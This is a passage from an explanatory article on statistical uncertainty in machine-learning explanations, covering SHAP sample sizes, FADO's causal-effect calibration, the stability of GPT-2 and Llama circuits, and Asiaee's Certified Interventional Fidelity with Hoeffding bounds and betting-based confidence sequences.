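An analyst can use the first few hundred copies to estimate how many more are needed for a given precision. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many copies. The number needed varies a lot between inputs. For images of the digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest precision tested and up to 20,000 at higher ones, so using the same number for every image would waste computation on some and give imprecise explanations of others. Choosing copies whose outputs the linear model predicts with the least certainty can reduce the total. In a test on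 photographs of French bulldogs, explanations stabilised within a couple of hundred copies this way, compared with over 1,000 when copies were chosen at random.

### Importance in a population

Analysts often summarise SHAP values by averaging their absolute values over many cases. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for this average when the aim is to explain the true relationship between features and outcome rather than a trained model's approximation of it.

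A trained model's errors can bias a feature's average absolute SHAP value. Suppose a feature has no real influence, but the model's SHAP value for it is 0.1 in half of the cases and −0.1 in the rest. The average absolute value is then 0.1 although the true importance is 0, and adding more cases narrows the interval around 0.1. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the largest part of such errors. They also replace the absolute value with a smooth approximation near zero, because the usual theory doesn't apply at the kink there. A bank that wants to explain its existing model doesn't need the correction terms, because 0.1 correctly describes what that model does.

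For conditional Shapley values, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves that its intervals contain the true importance at the stated rate when the dataset is large. It notes that shapr and xplainfi, two software packages that calculate such importances, provide no intervals with this guarantee.

Some recent work still relies on correlation to evaluate uncertainty estimates. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates intervals without retraining and checks whether they are wider where retraining on resampled data changes the SHAP values more. This supports using the intervals as a quick indicator of sensitivity to the training data, but it doesn't show how often they contain a true value.

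### When the causal structure is uncertain

*FADO*, which estimates the effects of interventions in the world from a table of data, shows how different correlation and calibration can be. Flaxman and colleagues resampled the table's rows 100 times and measured how much each estimated effect varied. Across several kinds of SCM, the rank correlation between this variation and the size of the error ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. But the intervals contained the true effect much less often than they should have. The table gives the results of the calibration test:

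| Kind of SCM | 95% intervals that contained the true effect | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, effects identifiable | 82% | 0.88 |
| Hidden confounder | 72% | 0.89 |
| Mixture of kinds | 65% | 0.78 |
| Small neural networks | 56% | 0.66 |
| Linear, effects not identifiable | 39% | 0.89 |

The last row has one of the highest correlations but by far the worst calibration. For features that affected the outcome, only 25% of its intervals contained the true effect. The earlier example of jobs and paid bills suggests why. FADO's best estimate of a job's effect was 0.8, halfway between the effects under two equally common explanations. Resampling applicants would always produce estimates close to 0.8, because every sample fits both explanations equally well. More data would narrow the interval without making it more accurate.

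Intervals can also exclude the true effect with real data. In the marketing experiment, the added column had a true effect of zero, but FADO's 95% interval for it ran from 0.67 to 1.32.

The widths are still useful for deciding which estimates to distrust. In tests on a physical device with measured effects and on real data with simulated outcomes, the average error fell steadily as the researchers discarded the most variable estimates, but not when they discarded estimates at random. But for CausalPFN, the similar network that estimates the effect of one specified treatment, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and error was close to zero in three tests.

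### How much circuits vary

Research on circuits inside networks rarely reports uncertainty. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time. The effect of a typical connection varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects by attribution patching, which uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

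Variation across inputs may reflect real differences, since a connection can matter more in some sentences than in others. Averaging also reduces its influence. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But circuit discovery keeps or removes each connection by comparing its average score with a cutoff, so a small change in a score near the cutoff can change which connections are included.

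Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three language models. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have this score if they shared about 14. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters, than in the smaller GPT-2.

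The index was 0.56 when the researchers resampled one dataset, but 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. This is surprising, because resampling is meant to imitate collecting new data. The 0.56 may therefore exaggerate how much circuits would vary in practice. The index also counts every connection equally, so a core of connections could stay the same while others change.

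The choice of settings had a larger effect. In one task, a language model had to complete a year so that it was later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the same method, which differed in how they replaced values and averaged scores, found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. An interval calculated with one version would not have shown that the other finds such a different circuit.

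Changing the corrupted prompts also changed the circuits. Méloux and colleagues created these prompts by adding random noise to the words' representations, and the Jaccard index varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. They recommend testing several noise levels and reporting how stable a circuit is under resampling. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that instability is consistent with there being several equally good explanations but doesn't prove it, because some of the instability may come from small samples and inaccurate approximations.

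### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee offers a way to attach reliable intervals to experiments inside a network. Certified Interventional Fidelity requires the researcher to state a distribution of inputs X, a distribution of interventions I, and a score Y between 0 and 1 for each run. The estimand is the average score:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

The score could be the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores. It could also be 1 when the network and a simpler model disagree after corresponding interventions and 0 when they agree, in which case 1 − θ is the simpler model's fidelity.

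If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives an interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed average is within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true one. Rearranging this gives the number of runs needed for an interval that extends ε to either side:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. An interval of ±0.05 therefore requires 3.69/0.005, or 738 runs, and an interval of ±0.01 requires about 18,400. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, but they grow if the researcher tests many components and reports the best one. To keep all 144 intervals for GPT-2 small's attention heads correct with 95% confidence, the researcher can divide δ by 144, which raises the number of runs needed for ±0.05 from 738 to 1,732 per head.

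### Checking the results early

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop when they seem convincing. This makes Hoeffding's interval unreliable, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however often somebody checks. A simple version uses Hoeffding's interval after n runs but replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all n. Reaching ±0.05 then takes 4,172 runs instead of 738.

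A second version is based on betting, and takes far fewer runs when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, which has to be set before the run. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The method rejects any m against which the gambler reaches $20.

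Suppose a simpler model agrees with the network on every run, and the gambler bets against a fidelity of 0.90 with the largest allowed λ, 0.5. Each run multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.90) = 1.05, so the gambler has more than $20 after 62 runs. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying a perfect match took 64 runs, slightly more than 62 because the bets start at zero and increase. The simple confidence sequence took 889 runs.

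### Looking for failures

A researcher who finds a failure will often want to test more interventions like it, but this makes failures look more common than they are. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution, divided by the probability that the researcher would choose it. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the stated distribution and fails half the time, while the rest never fail. The true failure rate is 5%. If the researcher devotes half the runs to this kind, 25% of the runs fail. Each failed run gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 5%.

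The researcher always draws a fixed share of the interventions from the stated distribution to prevent very large weights. Choosing the rest adaptively helped little in the experiments. The best adaptive method took a median of 118 runs to show that a model's fidelity was below 0.70, while ordinary random sampling took 88. The same method took 3,800 runs to certify a fidelity only slightly above 0.90, while random sampling took 1,217.

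### Results on digits and GPT-2

Asiaee applied the method to a network that classified handwritten digits and to smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. The interventions swapped randomly chosen units between two images. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits for indirect object identification by how much of the clean behaviour they restored. The table shows how many runs each method needed to certify a claim with 95% confidence:

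| Claim | Estimated score | Simple sequence | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 256 units: fidelity at least 0.90 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digits, 256 units: fidelity at least 0.95 | 0.990 | 6,888 | 252 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads: recovery at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads: recovery at least 0.95 | 0.972 | over 2,000 | 357 |

The digit results are for the version that kept the units whose values varied most, with a 10% chance of swapping each unit. At a 50% chance, the same version's fidelity was only 0.689, and no smaller version could be certified at 0.90. A certificate is therefore meaningful only together with the distribution of interventions used to obtain it. Averages can also hide rare failures. A circuit that restored the behaviour completely on 97% of prompts and not at all on the other 3% would have a recovery of 0.97.

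Asiaee checked calibration by repeating an experiment 500 times and stopping each run as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. At 95% confidence, the betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the simple intervals contained it in all of them.

According to Asiaee, the method shows how reliably a researcher has estimated the chosen score, not whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. The previous section described two rival accounts of the addition network, each tested by swapping its own sum. Both would receive a certificate of at least 0.90 after about 64 runs, although the network computes neither sum.
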